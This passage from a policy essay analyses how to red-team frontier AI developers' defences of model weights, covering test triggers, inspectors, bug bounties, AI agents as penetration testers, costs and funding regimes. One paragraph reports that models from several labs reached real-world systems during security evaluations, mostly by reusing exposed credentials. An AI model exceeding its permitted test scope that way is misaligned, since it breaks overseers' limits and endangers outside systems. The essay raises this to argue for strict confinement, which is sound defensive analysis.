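Crossing the capability threshold calls for a different response because it changes the likely attackers rather than the servers. A partial test by the usual small team would not cover that change.

Someone also has to decide which events should trigger a test. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), outlined possible legislation that could help. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes and supports a duty on companies to assess risks, including security risks, each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally. This assessment could be a cheap screen, followed by a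 test only if it found new copies, new access or a new class of attacker.

A developer that writes its own assessments might still split one large migration into ten small steps, each too minor to report. A cumulative trigger would help, such as requiring a test whenever the number of people and AI agents with access to the weights has grown by half since the last test. Defenders can also easily predict event-triggered tests, since everyone in the company knows about a new data centre. A random delay of one to three months would make the tests somewhat harder to predict, but would leave any weakness in the new data centre open for longer.

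### Testers and inspectors who stay

Gekker and colleagues suggest that continuous or nearly continuous attacks may be worth more than periodic ones. They support this with an analogy, not a comparison of results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site, in addition to visiting inspectors.

A resident inspector can check every morning that the two-person rule on the weights is switched on, and can see whether engineers have finished last month's repairs. But inspectors don't sneak in as a red team does, so they can't find out whether anyone would notice a spy. Two inspectors, at €120,000 a year each, would cost a fifth as much as a full test and would be a good supplement to it.

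A standing red team, which does carry out attacks, would cost €1.76 million a year: €1.32 million for four testers working 220 days each at €1,500 a day, and €440,000 for a full-time member of the developer's staff to manage them. That is more than a yearly full test costs, but it pays for far more days of attack. Each tester-day of attack costs €2,000 with the standing team and almost €5,000 in the full test, including overheads. With a standing team, the developer doesn't have to hire providers and assemble a control team each time.

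Over time, though, the team would stop seeing the company as an outsider does. After a year, its members would know which systems the engineers neglect, the defenders would know the testers' habits, and the two groups would probably be on friendly terms. Gekker and colleagues recommend rotating assessors, keeping auditing separate from advice, and giving governments the power to make spot checks. DORA addresses the same problem by requiring banks with internal testers to bring in outsiders for every third test.

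Anthropic already has something close to resident inspectors. Amodei writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators who have access much like an employee's, and he wants the law to require them at all frontier AI companies. They would judge whether safety practices and risk controls are adequate and verify that these work as described. A legislator could add the protection of model weights to their job. On-site evaluators would see engineers connect a new data centre without waiting for the company to report it. They could also enforce repair deadlines. Gekker and colleagues give the example of two weeks for urgent flaws and four for high-priority ones.

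Each evaluator would also be another insider whose account attackers would want to steal. Evaluators checking the controls around the weights should not have permission to copy the weights.

### Bug bounties

A bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report flaws, brings in many people with different habits. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professionals test a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. Together they found 49 different vulnerabilities, but the average participant found about seven and nobody found more than 13. Most participants found the same two, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. The researchers asked for at least ten hours of work from each participant, so a red team with twelve weeks should find a larger share.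 Even so, the results are a good reason not to rely on the same few testers for every test.

A bug bounty is a poor substitute for a red team. The rules normally forbid outsiders to deceive staff or go deeper into the network than they need to prove a flaw, so a bounty can reveal a way in without showing whether an attacker could reach the weights from there. The developer can't choose which systems people examine, and a year without reports may mean only that nobody looked. A dishonest finder could also sell the flaw to a state, and a state that budgets $10 million for a single operation might pay more than the developer.

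Bounty hunters may also become less varied. Irregular noted in late 2025 that an AI agent from the company XBOW had topped the leaderboard of HackerOne, a large bounty platform. If most bounty hunters come to use the same few models, they will tend to miss the same flaws.

### AI agents as testers

Lin and colleagues ran AI agents on the same university network as the ten professionals. Their system, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that assigns work to other models and a separate module that checks the findings. The better version came second, ahead of nine of the humans, and 82% of its 11 reports were valid. A version that cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, beat only five of the ten, and just over half of its reports were valid. Eight of the ten humans submitted no invalid reports.

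Those agents used models from 2025, and later models are much better. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 found 31 confirmed flaws in a practice network for $112. The paper estimates that a junior human tester would cost $1,200 to $2,400 for the same coverage, but calls the comparison illustrative because the network is vulnerable by design and a human also offers judgement and advice on repairs. Without the software built around the model, Opus 4.8 found 18 flaws and cost $149.

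AISI's Zero Energy network was a harder target, and GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run there took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is strong evidence that AI can find attack paths, but it can't show how often defenders would catch the AI. Companies can already buy AI-run tests. Amazon's service launched commercially in March 2026, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026).

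AI tests need to be repeated, and low prices make that possible. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) analysed 400 runs against one unchanging target. Even the most reliable model fully succeeded in only 85% of its runs, and the paper concludes that a single run is not enough to judge by. If an agent finds an attack path in one run out of 20, a developer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At AISI's median of $168 a run, 59 runs cost just under $10,000.

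Most of the cost is human supervision. In the university study, a researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them, while the university's IT staff monitored the network. A run of about 15 hours would take two working days of a tester's time, or €3,000. Weekly runs would cost €156,000 a year for supervision and less than €9,000 for computing. If each run costs roughly €3,200 and agents can find two of the four lasting attack paths that open each year, the formula for the test interval gives a best interval of about 9 days when an open path costs $5 million a year, and about 29 days when it costs $0.5 million.

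The supervision is necessary. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed credentials. No agent in the university study left its permitted area, but a developer that switches off a model's safeguards and tells it to look for a way to reach the weights should confine it strictly and limit what it can do if it reaches them.

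AI testers also raise a problem of independence. A developer that uses its own model can keep the results on its own machines, and that model may be stronger than any on the market. However, it may miss the same flaws as the AI agents that wrote and reviewed the company's code. A rival's model would miss different flaws, but using it over the internet could leave a record of the developer's weaknesses on a competitor's servers. Running a copy of an outside model on the developer's own hardware would avoid both problems, if the model's owner agreed or its weights were open.

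AI tests can replace much of the routine search for flaws but not yet the covert attacks by human testers, because published results don't measure how well AI agents evade alert defenders or exploit a company's staff.

### A test as a condition of release

Amodei's proposed law would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much stronger new model to help build later ones. A threat-led test would not fit in that period because the attack alone lasts at least 84 days. That is longer than a 60-day wait and would leave at most six days of a 90-day wait for the rest of the test. Anthropic's own voluntary period is only 14 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

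Testing at the end of training is also late, because a spy can steal the weights as soon as the developer saves a useful copy, even if it never releases the model. A condition on the start of training would protect the weights from the beginning. Anthropic recently set itself a loose condition of this kind. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

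Amodei called that delay "very substantial", according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Requiring a new full test before every training run would mean waiting at least 42 weeks, which few developers would accept. A more practical rule would let a developer start training if it had completed a full test within the past two years, fixed and retested the urgent findings, and carried out any test triggered by a later event. Similarly, some places require drivers to have a valid inspection certificate, but not a new inspection before each journey.

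A partial test of the systems that hold the new model would then fit in the waiting period after training. If the testers were already under contract, they could spend two weeks preparing and four attacking, and the developer could spend the next two replaying the attack and repairing urgent flaws, for a total of 56 days. Fourteen days would be enough to retrace known attack paths and run AI agents many times.

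Testing during a wait that the law already requires would not delay research further. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. A hold on training may not slow research much either. Lifland estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. If that is roughly right, the main cost of holding back a training run for repairs is commercial.

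A release condition could also weaken the test. If a developer can't launch a model when the red team reaches the weights, it has an incentive to hire lenient testers and argue for a narrow scope. The condition should therefore depend on whether repairs are finished, which a second team can check, and not on whether the red team failed. Amodei wants the government to have the power, under a well-defined process, to block releases and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk. An authority with that power could still stop a developer that left open a known route to its weights.

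### Three years for one developer

The calendar below combines these methods for an invented developer. It assumes the developer takes six weeks to prepare each full test, as the British timetable suggests, and that each retest costs €30,000 for testers and €20,000 for engineers.

| Date | Activity | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2027 | Full test, with the attack from mid-April to mid-July | Start of the schedule | €1.19 million |
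| February 2028 | Retest of repairs | Remediation plan | €0.05 million |
| May–June 2028 | Partial test of a new cloud provider | The provider received the weights in March | €0.30 million |
| September–October 2028 | Partial test of the systems that hold a new model | Much stronger model, tested during a 60-day wait | €0.30 million |
| January–November 2029 | Full test by a new provider | Two years since the last one began | €1.19 million |
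| December 2029 | Retest of repairs | Remediation plan | €0.05 million |
| All three years | Weekly AI tests | Fixed schedule | €0.50 million |
| All three years | Two resident inspectors | Permanent presence | €0.72 million |
| All three years | Bug bounties | Reports from outsiders | €0.60 million |
| Total | | | €4.90 million |

The authority should randomly shift the second full test by a few months, because defenders who remember the first attack would otherwise expect another in April. The AI tests should continue during the covert attacks, since a pause would reveal that a red team was at work. The AI tests can run from marked machines, so that defenders can tell their traffic from the red team's. An intruder who took over one of those machines could easily hide in the test traffic, so the developer would have to guard the machines closely.

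The total is about four times the cost of one full test every three years. Without the inspectors and bounties it falls to €3.58 million, almost exactly the cost of a full test every year for three years. Compared with yearly testing, the developer gets two full tests instead of three, but also gets two partial tests soon after important changes, about 156 AI runs, and more than a year between full tests to make repairs. That looks like a better use of the money, unless full tests keep finding serious attack paths that the smaller ones miss. If the second full test also had to imitate a state, it would add about €2.5 million and run into 2030.

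A developer willing to spend only €2 million could keep one full test, one partial test and the weekly AI runs. It should not drop the full test to pay for more partial tests or AI runs, because only the full test shows whether the defenders would notice an intruder anywhere on the way to the weights.

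## Who would pay, and how other small sectors do it

The three-year calendar for one developer came to €4.9 million. Whoever pays usually has a say in choosing the testers, and a developer that picks its own testers can affect what they find.

### When the tested firm hires the tester

Under TIBER-EU, the firm selects both outside providers and signs the contracts, and the ECB makes it solely responsible for finding suitable ones. The authority staffs its own team of test managers.

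A firm in this position has a reason to prefer a weak test, mainly because a finding could delay a major model. A cheaper team might save the developer €100,000 or €200,000 of the €420,000 that the two providers charge in the worked bill, but a lenient team that spares it a delay can be worth much more. Even an honest developer may end up with a lenient team by rehiring one that caused little trouble last time.

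The testers also have a reason to please their client. The ECB requires a red-team provider to have five references, which presumably come from firms the provider has tested. A provider that embarrassed those firms may find it harder to win the next contract.

The ECB has several safeguards against this. Before signing, the firm must give the test manager evidence that the providers meet the rules on experience, insurance and conflicts of interest, and the test manager can block the contract. During the test, the test manager can speak to the testers directly instead of relying on the firm's account, and must approve the intelligence report and the attack plan.

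The test manager can also invalidate the test. The ECB's grounds include a provider that repeatedly fails to do its job, gross negligence, strong signs of foul play, and anything that compromises the test's quality, safety or secrecy. The firm may still finish an invalidated test for its own benefit, but it gets no attestation. A developer could therefore spend over €1 million and most of a year without meeting its obligation.

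The threat of invalidation strongly deters fraud, but it is less effective against lack of effort. A test manager can see that a team skipped a scenario, but not that it missed an attack path a better team would have found. Invalidation is also so drastic that most managers would probably want clear proof first.

Some of the best evidence on what happens when companies pay their own auditors comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. These auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. In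 the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors in this group reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. A smokestack reading is also easier to repeat than a twelve-week attack. But the basic design would suit AI developers. The authority could keep a list of qualified teams, assign one to each test at an agreed rate, and send the developer the bill. British financial regulators can already appoint an outside expert to review a bank and make the bank pay.

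The authority could also send in a second team to check the first one's work. Four testers for two weeks would cost €60,000. If the authority did this after one test in three, the average cost would be €20,000 per test, or less than 2% of the developer's total. One missed attack path would be weak evidence of poor work, since good testers miss things too, but a provider that missed obvious paths at three developers would need to explain why.

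Random assignment needs enough teams to choose from. If only three were qualified and one was ruled out because it already worked for the developer, the developer would have an even chance of guessing which team was coming. Random assignment would still give the authority some benefit, because the testers would no longer depend on the developer for their next job.

### Government teams

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to pay for intelligence agencies to test AI infrastructure and for private security firms to try separately to poison the models. They cite as a precedent Eligible Receiver 97, a classified US Defense Department exercise in 1997. A team from the National Security Agency (NSA) simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure, using only public tools and off-the-shelf equipment, and found the defences inadequate. The findings led to the creation of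 what eventually became US Cyber Command.

This precedent supports government involvement more than government funding. A commercial team could have used the same public tools. The government contributed the authority to attack those networks and the power to act on the results, and it would have both even if developers paid for the testers.

A government team doesn't need to win its next contract from the developer, which removes the main reason to test leniently. But if an intelligence agency's team breaks in through an unknown flaw in widely used software, the agency may want to keep the flaw for use against foreign targets instead of having the software's maker fix it. Banerjee and Aarne propose classifying the results and sharing anonymised lessons with the other participating companies. Classification would keep attack paths from spies, but it would also make it hard for outsiders to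 check whether the agency had held anything back. Any agreement should at least require the team to tell the developer about every weakness it used.

Public funding also saves the developer less than it seems to. In the worked bill, the developer's own staff account for €700,000 of the €1.19 million total. Even if the red team and the intelligence were free, the developer would still pay about 59% of the cost, as well as paying for the repairs.

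The number of tests would depend on the public budget, as it does for British government departments under GBEST. An agency that lost a tenth of its funding might have to postpone even an urgent test, while a developer with billions in revenue would not.

### A levy, as on the EU's technology providers

Under a levy, developers pay the authority, which hires the testers. A developer can't save money by asking for an easier test, because it pays the same either way. But the authority is spending the developers' money, so it has less reason to look for a good price.

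The EU already charges a levy to a small group of companies. Under DORA, the three European Supervisory Authorities directly oversee the technology companies that many financial firms depend on. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) reported that the first list of these companies, published on 18 November 2025, had 19 names. They include large cloud companies, data centre operators, network providers and makers of specialised financial software.

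The three European Supervisory Authorities started from the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, as CNMV's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party service providers* (2025) describes. They then judged how much of the financial system relied on each provider and how hard it would be to replace, and let the providers respond before the final decision. The oversight examines whether the providers manage their risks properly. It follows a yearly plan for each provider and does not routinely include a covert attack. The authorities began the oversight in 2026 after a year of preparation, according to the European Banking Authority's *Single Programming Document Years 2026-2028* (2025).

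*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1505* sets the fees that technology companies pay for oversight of their services to financial firms. Each year the authorities estimate the full cost of oversight, including choosing the companies and following up on recommendations. They divide the total in proportion to each company's EU revenue from those services. Each company pays at least €50,000, because some administrative costs are the same for everyone. The first companies chosen split the first bill equally.

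A company has to supply audited revenue figures by the end of the year. If it can't separate out its revenue from financial clients, the authorities count its EU revenue from all clients. If it can't separate out its EU revenue either, they count its worldwide revenue. This gives companies a good reason to keep proper records. The same rule would be useful for Google, which develops AI inside a much larger business. If Google didn't supply an audited figure for its AI revenue, the authority could base the charge on all of Google's revenue.

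The sums are modest so far. The EBA's *Annual Accounts 2025* (2026) record €1.87 million in fees for the first year. The EBA (2025) lists ten posts funded by these fees. At its average 2025 cost of about €180,000 per employee, ten posts would cost €1.8 million, close to the fee income, so the levy seems to pay mainly for staff. This average also suggests that the earlier assumption of €120,000 for a test manager may be low. At €180,000, the authority's share of a test would rise from about €70,000 to €108,000.

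In its *Budget 2026* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), another of the three, expects €3.1 million in fees from the technology companies in 2026, an average of €164,000 each. The EBA's *Budget 2026* (2025) gives no comparable figure because it combines these fees with those for crypto and derivatives, for a total of €6.5 million.

ESMA also charges some much smaller groups. It expects €4.1 million from the non-EU clearing houses that matter most to the EU. It put two London clearing houses in this category after Brexit, so if the number is still two, they pay about €2 million each. Securitisation repositories, which collect data on bundled loans, pay €436,000 in total, and ESMA registered two in 2021. A handful of companies can evidently pay for their own supervision. It helps that ESMA spreads the cost of its offices, lawyers and IT across 13 such fee streams,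 which cover about a third of its budget.

A levy is harder to use at the start. The EBA was allowed to hire 20 people, paid for by fees, to supervise issuers of significant crypto tokens. By the end of 2025 it had filled none of those posts, because no token had yet qualified as significant and there were no issuers to charge. An AI authority would need experienced test managers before its first test, so it would have to borrow them from a financial supervisor, start with public money, or charge developers in advance.

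Developers that operate in several places could also face several levies. The EBA avoids this for the technology companies by invoicing them for all three authorities and passing on the others' shares. American, British and European authorities could also send a single bill if they agreed to accept one test.

Splitting the cost in proportion to revenue would work differently for AI developers. Suppose an authority spends €2 million a year on five developers, with revenues of €50 billion, €50 billion, €10 billion, €1 billion and €100 million. The two largest would each pay about €900,000. The smallest developer's share would be about €1,800, so it would pay the €50,000 minimum.

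The Commission argues that revenue reflects how much effort overseers devote to each company. This is plausible for cloud companies, since more can go wrong at one with more financial clients. It is less plausible for AI developers, because one with few customers can hold model weights as dangerous as OpenAI's, and a red team would need about as long to test its defences. A levy based on revenue would in practice make large developers pay for part of small developers' tests.

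### An industry pool, as at US nuclear plants

US nuclear plants, with about 95 reactors at roughly 55 sites, undergo something closer to a threat-led test. A 2005 law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to test the guards at each site at least every three years, the same interval as for banks. In these force-on-force exercises, mock attackers with simulated weapons try to reach the equipment that keeps the reactor safe. Plants get weeks of notice, partly because a second shift of armed guards has to protect the real plant during the exercise. Plants also hold their own exercises every year.

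The plants pay for nearly all of this. By law, the NRC must recover almost its whole budget from the companies it licenses, apart from some excluded activities. It bills each plant by the hour for inspections and licensing work, and recovers most of the rest through an annual fee, recently around $5 million per reactor.

Plant owners complained that as old reactors closed, the remaining ones would have to cover more of the NRC's overheads, and in 2019 Congress capped the annual fee. A regime with very few payers is more exposed to this problem. If five developers split fixed costs of €3 million equally, each pays €600,000. If two of them merge, the four remaining developers each pay €750,000, a rise of 25%.

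The industry also shared its mock attackers. In 2004 its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, hired the security company Wackenhut to supply them. Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half of the plants, so its attackers would sometimes face their own colleagues. The arrangement understandably drew heavy criticism, even though the NRC still designed the exercises and judged the results.

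An AI fund could go wrong in the same way. The developers would pay into a pool, and a joint body would hire the testers. This would prevent any single developer from choosing a lenient team, though the developers might all prefer one. The joint body might also choose a company that already sells security services to most of its members, since such companies know AI systems best.

Nuclear plants have a partial remedy for this. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute, up to more than $150 million per reactor. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to want the other plants well run. AI developers could agree to share the cost of a theft in the same way, and would then want each other to be tested strictly. But if five developers split the $5 billion loss from the earlier example equally, each would owe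 $1 billion, so none is likely to volunteer for such an agreement.

A fund would have fewer problems if it paid for shared threat information but not for the attacks. The ECB recommends that each country produce a general report on the threats to its financial sector, which the authority, an industry body or a group of firms can commission. The intelligence provider for each test then adds information specific to the firm being tested. In the worked bill, this intelligence costs each developer €60,000. If half of the work were the same for all five developers, sharing that half would reduce the cost to €36,000 each.

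That is a small saving, but the report might also be better, because a national intelligence agency could review it once for everyone. Competitors would have to be careful about what else they shared. Banerjee and Aarne warn that existing antitrust protections may not cover information about attacks on machine learning, and want the US government to create an explicit exemption.

### Covert tests in British telecoms

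British regulations from 2022 require telecoms network providers to run tests that imitate a real attacker's techniques, without letting the staff who would respond anticipate them. Providers must test as much as is appropriate and proportionate, but at no fixed interval. TBEST, the sector's threat-led testing scheme, is meant for the largest providers.

Ofcom, the regulator, can also assess a provider's security itself or appoint someone else to do it. The provider then has to cooperate and pay Ofcom's reasonable costs. Ofcom covers its general running costs by charging companies a yearly fee based on turnover, and the smallest companies are exempt.

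| Regime | Companies covered | What happens | How often | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technology providers | 19 | Examination of risk management | Yearly plan for each company | The companies, by revenue, with a €50,000 minimum |
| US nuclear plants | About 55 sites | Mock armed attack, announced in advance | At least every three years | The plants, through hourly and annual fees |
| British telecoms | Mainly the largest network providers | Covert attack on networks | No fixed interval | The provider, plus charges by turnover for Ofcom |

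In all three, the companies bear most of the cost. The British rules offer AI developers a useful compromise. A developer could hire its own testers for the routine test, and the authority could appoint a second team, at the developer's expense, whenever it doubted the result. Developers that bought good tests would rarely have to pay for a second.

### What developers can afford

For a large developer with revenue of, say, $50 billion a year, a $1 million test every year would cost 0.002% of revenue. Even a $10 million test would cost only 0.02%.

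Nuclear operators pay a far larger share of their revenue. A one-gigawatt reactor produces about 8 million megawatt-hours a year. At an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, it earns $320 million. A $5 million annual fee is 1.6% of that, which is 800 times the share the large developer would pay for a yearly test. The fee pays for regulating the whole plant, so it isn't directly comparable to the cost of a security test, but it shows that the US government is willing to charge an industry much more than a threat-led test would cost.

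At these amounts, even a developer that loses money despite its revenue would have only a weak objection to the expense. The staff time is a stronger objection. A test takes about 350 days of employees' time, some of it from security engineers who would otherwise be fixing known weaknesses. A developer can't quickly hire more people with the same skills, and public funding for the red team wouldn't change that.

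Developers could pay for the tests, since the cost is low relative to their revenue. That doesn't establish that the tests are worth having, because a useless test would be just as affordable.

### Does harm to others justify public money?

Gekker and colleagues want public funding because each extra layer of security costs more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. They suggest direct funding, tax incentives, or government contracts for developers that reach a verified level of security.

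The diagnosis is right, but it supports charging developers at least as strongly as it supports subsidising them. If a chemical plant might poison its neighbours, the usual answer is to make its owner pay for the safety valves. A subsidy would keep the price of the dangerous product below its full cost, and companies would produce more of it.

A subsidy would also have to cover most of the cost of each test. In the earlier example, a theft costs the developer $0.5 billion and everyone else $4.5 billion, so the developer bears only a tenth of the loss. The best test interval in the formula depends on the cost of a test divided by the loss, so the developer would choose the interval that is best for society only if it also paid just a tenth of the cost. The government would have to pay the other $900,000 of every $1 million test. At the ideal interval of 3.8 months, the subsidy would be about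 $2.8 million a year for each developer, if such frequent tests were possible.

A legal requirement would produce the same tests without public spending. It could also make developers fix the weaknesses found, which a subsidy for tests would leave up to them. Applying the rule to all developers would largely address Gekker and colleagues' concern that developers see security spending as a competitive disadvantage. Gekker and colleagues list common minimum requirements as one option.

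The better argument for public money is that taxpayers normally pay for defence against foreign states. US nuclear rules follow this principle. A plant's owner has to protect it against the attackers that the NRC specifies, but does not have to defend it against enemies of the United States, including foreign governments, because that is the military's job.

The same dividing line would work badly for AI. It would make developers responsible for stopping criminals, roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, and the government responsible for everything from SL4 upwards. An army can defend a nuclear plant from an invading force, but nothing comparable keeps a foreign hacker away from a developer's login page. Only the developer can remove an engineer's unnecessary access or change how its helpdesk resets passwords.

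Dividing the cost by who can do the work makes more sense. Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI laboratories could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years through private investment. They think SL5 would take at least five years and active help from national security agencies. By this reasoning, developers should pay for commercial tests, including the €3.7 million imitation of a state attack. The government would contribute what developers cannot buy, such as classified intelligence and the agencies' own hackers.

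The government could charge for some of this too. Ten agency testers working for 24 weeks, at €180,000 per person-year, would cost about €1 million. A large developer could easily pay that. But the payment would not create more skilled hackers, so the agency would still have to decide whether to assign them to a developer's network or a foreign target.

Public money is easiest to justify for work that helps everyone but that no single developer would pay for, such as a shared specification for red teams, research into how often testers miss attack paths, and the salaries of the first test managers. Gekker and colleagues' broader call for joint investment deserves more caution, because it is one of the recommendations Irregular could profit from.

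### Smaller developers

The same test can be trivial for one developer and ruinous for another.

| Yearly revenue | $1 million test every year | $4 million test every year |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.002% | 0.008% |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| $50 million | 2% | 8% |
| $5 million | 20% | 80% |

Banerjee and Aarne's proposals would exempt most of the companies in the lower rows. They cover only systems that match the most capable existing models, and exclude those trained on much smaller budgets. This keeps costs down for companies whose models pose little risk to the public.

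Revenue is a poor guide to which companies can afford a test. A start-up might raise $2 billion from investors, train a model near the frontier and sell nothing for two years. Under a levy based on revenue, it would pay only the minimum, though a $1 million test would cost 0.05% of the money it had raised. An authority could avoid this by basing the fee on computing spending, or on the larger of revenue and spending.

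If a developer publishes a model's weights, there is no point in testing whether a spy could steal them. A test would still make sense for models that the developer has not yet released or means to keep private.

Small developers could also share tests. The ECB allows a joint test, with one red team and one intelligence provider, when several organisations rely on the same systems. Four start-ups that kept their weights with the same cloud company could split the providers' €420,000 and pay €105,000 each. A joint test might need more testers or more time, which would reduce the saving. Each company would also have to do its own risk assessment. None would want its rivals to read about its weaknesses, so it would help that the ECB lets participants submit separate documents.

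If a small developer with a near-frontier model still couldn't afford a proper test, the larger ones should cover part of the cost through the levy. A state that wants such a model will probably steal one from the company with the weakest security. Exempting the small developer would save perhaps $1 million a year but leave the easiest target untested.

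## Whether a few developers justify a testing regime of their own

A law that makes threat-led tests compulsory has to define which companies must take them. The fewer companies it covers, the more each must pay towards running the regime.

### How many companies there are

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, whatever the developer's revenue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies above 10²⁶ operations and reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds.

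The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, also starts at 10²⁶ operations. It defines two higher tiers by a company's revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

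Developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used, so any count of frontier developers is approximate. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published safety policies. Two of them, Magic and Cohere, probably earn too little to meet California's revenue threshold, and Naver and G42 may not have trained a large enough model. That leaves Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, though it is uncertain whether the last three have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* also puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five.

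| Definition | Rough number of companies |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | 5–8 |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, main duties | 5–10 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | 6–12 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | 15–25 |

These are estimates, and their upper ends allow for Chinese companies and well-funded start-ups. The EU figure is the least certain because its threshold is ten times lower. The best way to check it is against the list of systemic-risk models that the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish.

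A regulator can't test every company its law covers. California could in principle fine a Chinese developer that sells its models in the state, but it couldn't send a red team into a data centre in Hangzhou.

The revenue thresholds would also exempt the start-up in the earlier example, which raises $2 billion and sells nothing for two years, from the main duties of SB 53 and from both upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act. The EU's definition would include it. A threshold based on computing power or spending makes more sense for a rule about theft, because a stolen model is equally dangerous whether or not its developer had customers.

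The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. If better training methods let a company build an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

### What the regime costs before the first test

The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention threat-led tests, but it gives an idea of the work needed to start a regime. Officials would have to write minimum requirements for developers, license outside assessors, check that the assessors are independent of the AI industry, and set up a secure channel for sensitive reports. The main rules would be due within 180 days.

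A testing regime would need much the same. The table gives illustrative costs, using the EBA's average of €180,000 per employee.

| Fixed cost | Assumption | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Trained test managers | Two, the minimum for working in pairs | €360,000 |
| Other staff | A head, a lawyer, an AI infrastructure specialist and a vetting officer | €720,000 |
| Rules, test specification and training | €2 million once, spread over five years | €400,000 |
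| Provider vetting | Background checks and technical trials | €170,000 |
| Secure handling of findings | Isolated computers, guarded rooms and security clearances | €500,000 |
| General threat report | One report for all the companies | €100,000 |
| Total | | €2,250,000 |

At the Dutch rate of about 0.6 of a person-year per test, two test managers can follow three tests a year, so a regime with more tests would need more managers. If each company undergoes a full test every two years, its own cost of about €1.12 million per test comes to €560,000 a year.

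| | 5 companies | 10 companies | 50 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tests per year | 2.5 | 5 | 25 |
| Fixed costs | €2.25 million | €2.25 million | €2.25 million |
| Extra test managers | – | €0.18 million | €2.34 million |
| Authority's cost per company | €450,000 | €243,000 | €92,000 |
| Company's own cost | €560,000 | €560,000 | €560,000 |
| Total per company, per year | €1.01 million | €0.80 million | €0.65 million |

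The authority adds about 80% to what each company already spends on tests if there are five companies, and 16% if there are fifty. A regime for five companies is clearly inefficient, but the extra €360,000 a year is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. Even if the fixed costs were twice as high, each of the five companies would pay €900,000 a year towards them, less than the cost of one ordinary test.

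An authority shouldn't add companies just to spread the cost. Expanding the regime from ten companies to fifty would save the first ten about €1.5 million a year in total, while the other forty would pay about €26 million. The expansion is worthwhile only if those forty have model weights that need this much protection.

### Would the tests achieve their aim?

Under EU law, a measure is proportionate if it is suited to its aim, no lighter measure would achieve that aim equally well, and its burden does not outweigh the gain. The aim here is to make the theft of model weights less likely.

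Gekker and colleagues think commercial red teams can generally simulate OC3 attackers and some at OC4, but that none can fully simulate OC5, the best state attackers. How much this limit matters depends on how reliably real OC5 attackers succeed.

Suppose ten attack paths are open, and a test leads the developer to close six of them. If an attacker has a 5% chance of succeeding through each path, the overall chance of theft falls from 40% to 19%. If the attacker has a 50% chance on each path, it falls only from 99.9% to 94%. The test is therefore most useful against capable but fallible attackers, such as criminals and states in their routine operations. A state that makes the theft a top priority would probably get in through one of the four remaining paths.

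Many real weaknesses don't require such an attacker. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several lapses at Anthropic in 2026 besides the access that people gained through a supplier. In March, a misconfigured content management system revealed information about Mythos Preview before the company meant to announce it, and later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code. A state would also use an easy way in, since it could then keep a zero-day for another target.

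Not all of these lapses support threat-led tests, though. A routine scan or a check before release might have caught both March mistakes for much less money. The supplier incident is better evidence, because the intruders moved from one company's platform to another's models, and a narrow test of either system could have missed the connection.

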